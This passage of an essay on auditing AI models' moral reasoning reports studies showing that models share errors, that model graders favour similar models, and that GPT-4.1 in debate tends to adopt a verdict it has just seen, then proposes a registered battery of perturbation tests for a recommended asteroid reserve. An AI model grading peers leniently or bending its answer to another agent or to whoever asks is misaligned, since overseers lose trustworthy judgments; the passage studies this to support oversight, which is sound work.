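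There is good evidence that models share mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as graders favour models similar to themselves. If a company has one model grade another's moral reasoning, the grader could therefore approve a mistake because it makes the same one.

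Both studies needed answer keys to identify the errors, so nobody has a comparable figure for moral questions. In *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues found that seven leading models mostly reached the same ethical decisions. They assumed that all seven had learned from much the same text, which is plausible, though companies rarely disclose their training data. Models agree less on difficult cases. In the Reddit disputes, pairs of models gave the same verdict 63% to 77% of the time.

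In the 2026 debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, no method they tried for combining the opinions of a panel of AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with larger panels. When the panel was made up of copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it.

Agreement that models reach by talking to one another is even weaker evidence. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models discuss 1,000 contested disputes until they agreed or ran out of rounds. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its verdict first and GPT-4.1 answered second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. With the order reversed, the figure was about 40%. The gap arose because GPT-4.1 tended to adopt a verdict it had just seen. When the models answered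 simultaneously, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, while the other models often did. An auditor should therefore collect every model's verdict before any model sees another's.

Disagreement is more useful to an auditor than agreement. If one model recommends a tenth and another recommends nothing, at least one of them is wrong, or the question has no single right answer. The auditor can then compare the transcripts to find the estimate or premise on which the models differ.

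### A test for the asteroid reserve

The international body could begin by removing the chairman's opinion and asking the question 50 times in the same words. It should record the recommended share each time, since a model that moves from 10% to 4% has changed its answer even if it still favours a reserve. It would then make the changes below, having registered them and the results it expects in advance.

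| Change | Result that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| Reword the question, reorder the evidence or move the instructions | The share varies more than it does between identical requests |
| Ask what share people now may use, instead of what share to hold back | The two answers do not add up to the whole |
| Add that most experts favour a twentieth, or a fifth | The share follows the remark |
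| Have a mining company pose the question, and then a poor country | The share follows the interests of whoever asks |
| Add strong evidence that thieves would empty a reserve within a century | The share stays at a tenth |
| Triple the estimated loss to poor countries | The share stays at a tenth |
| Ask about an invented resource with very different figures | The share is again a tenth |
| Ask models from other developers, separately | The shares differ widely, or match although the estimates behind them conflict |

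The last two changes test whether the model calculated the share at all. A tenth is a round number and the share people traditionally owed the church, so a model could recommend it just because it is familiar. If one model's estimate of the number of future people is ten times another's and both still recommend a tenth, their calculations probably had little effect on the recommendation.

Some variation is normal, so the body should compare each new set of runs with the spread among the original 50. Even then, if each of 20 changes has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The body should therefore repeat any failed test with new runs before drawing a conclusion. Testing 20 changes on five models, with 50 runs per change on each model, would take 5,000 runs.

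A failed test should count for more than a passed one. If the share changes to match whatever view experts are said to hold, delegates have a good reason to reject it, however persuasive the transcript is. If the share passes every test, they can rule out some accidents of wording and some kinds of pressure, but not a bias that all the models learned in training.

The results may also differ between parts of the verdict. The models might recommend some reserve in nearly every run, while the share they recommend ranges from 3% to 25% depending on how the body asks. The delegates could then take the case for a reserve seriously but treat the one-tenth figure as arbitrary. They would have to choose the share themselves, using the estimates that held up in the tests.
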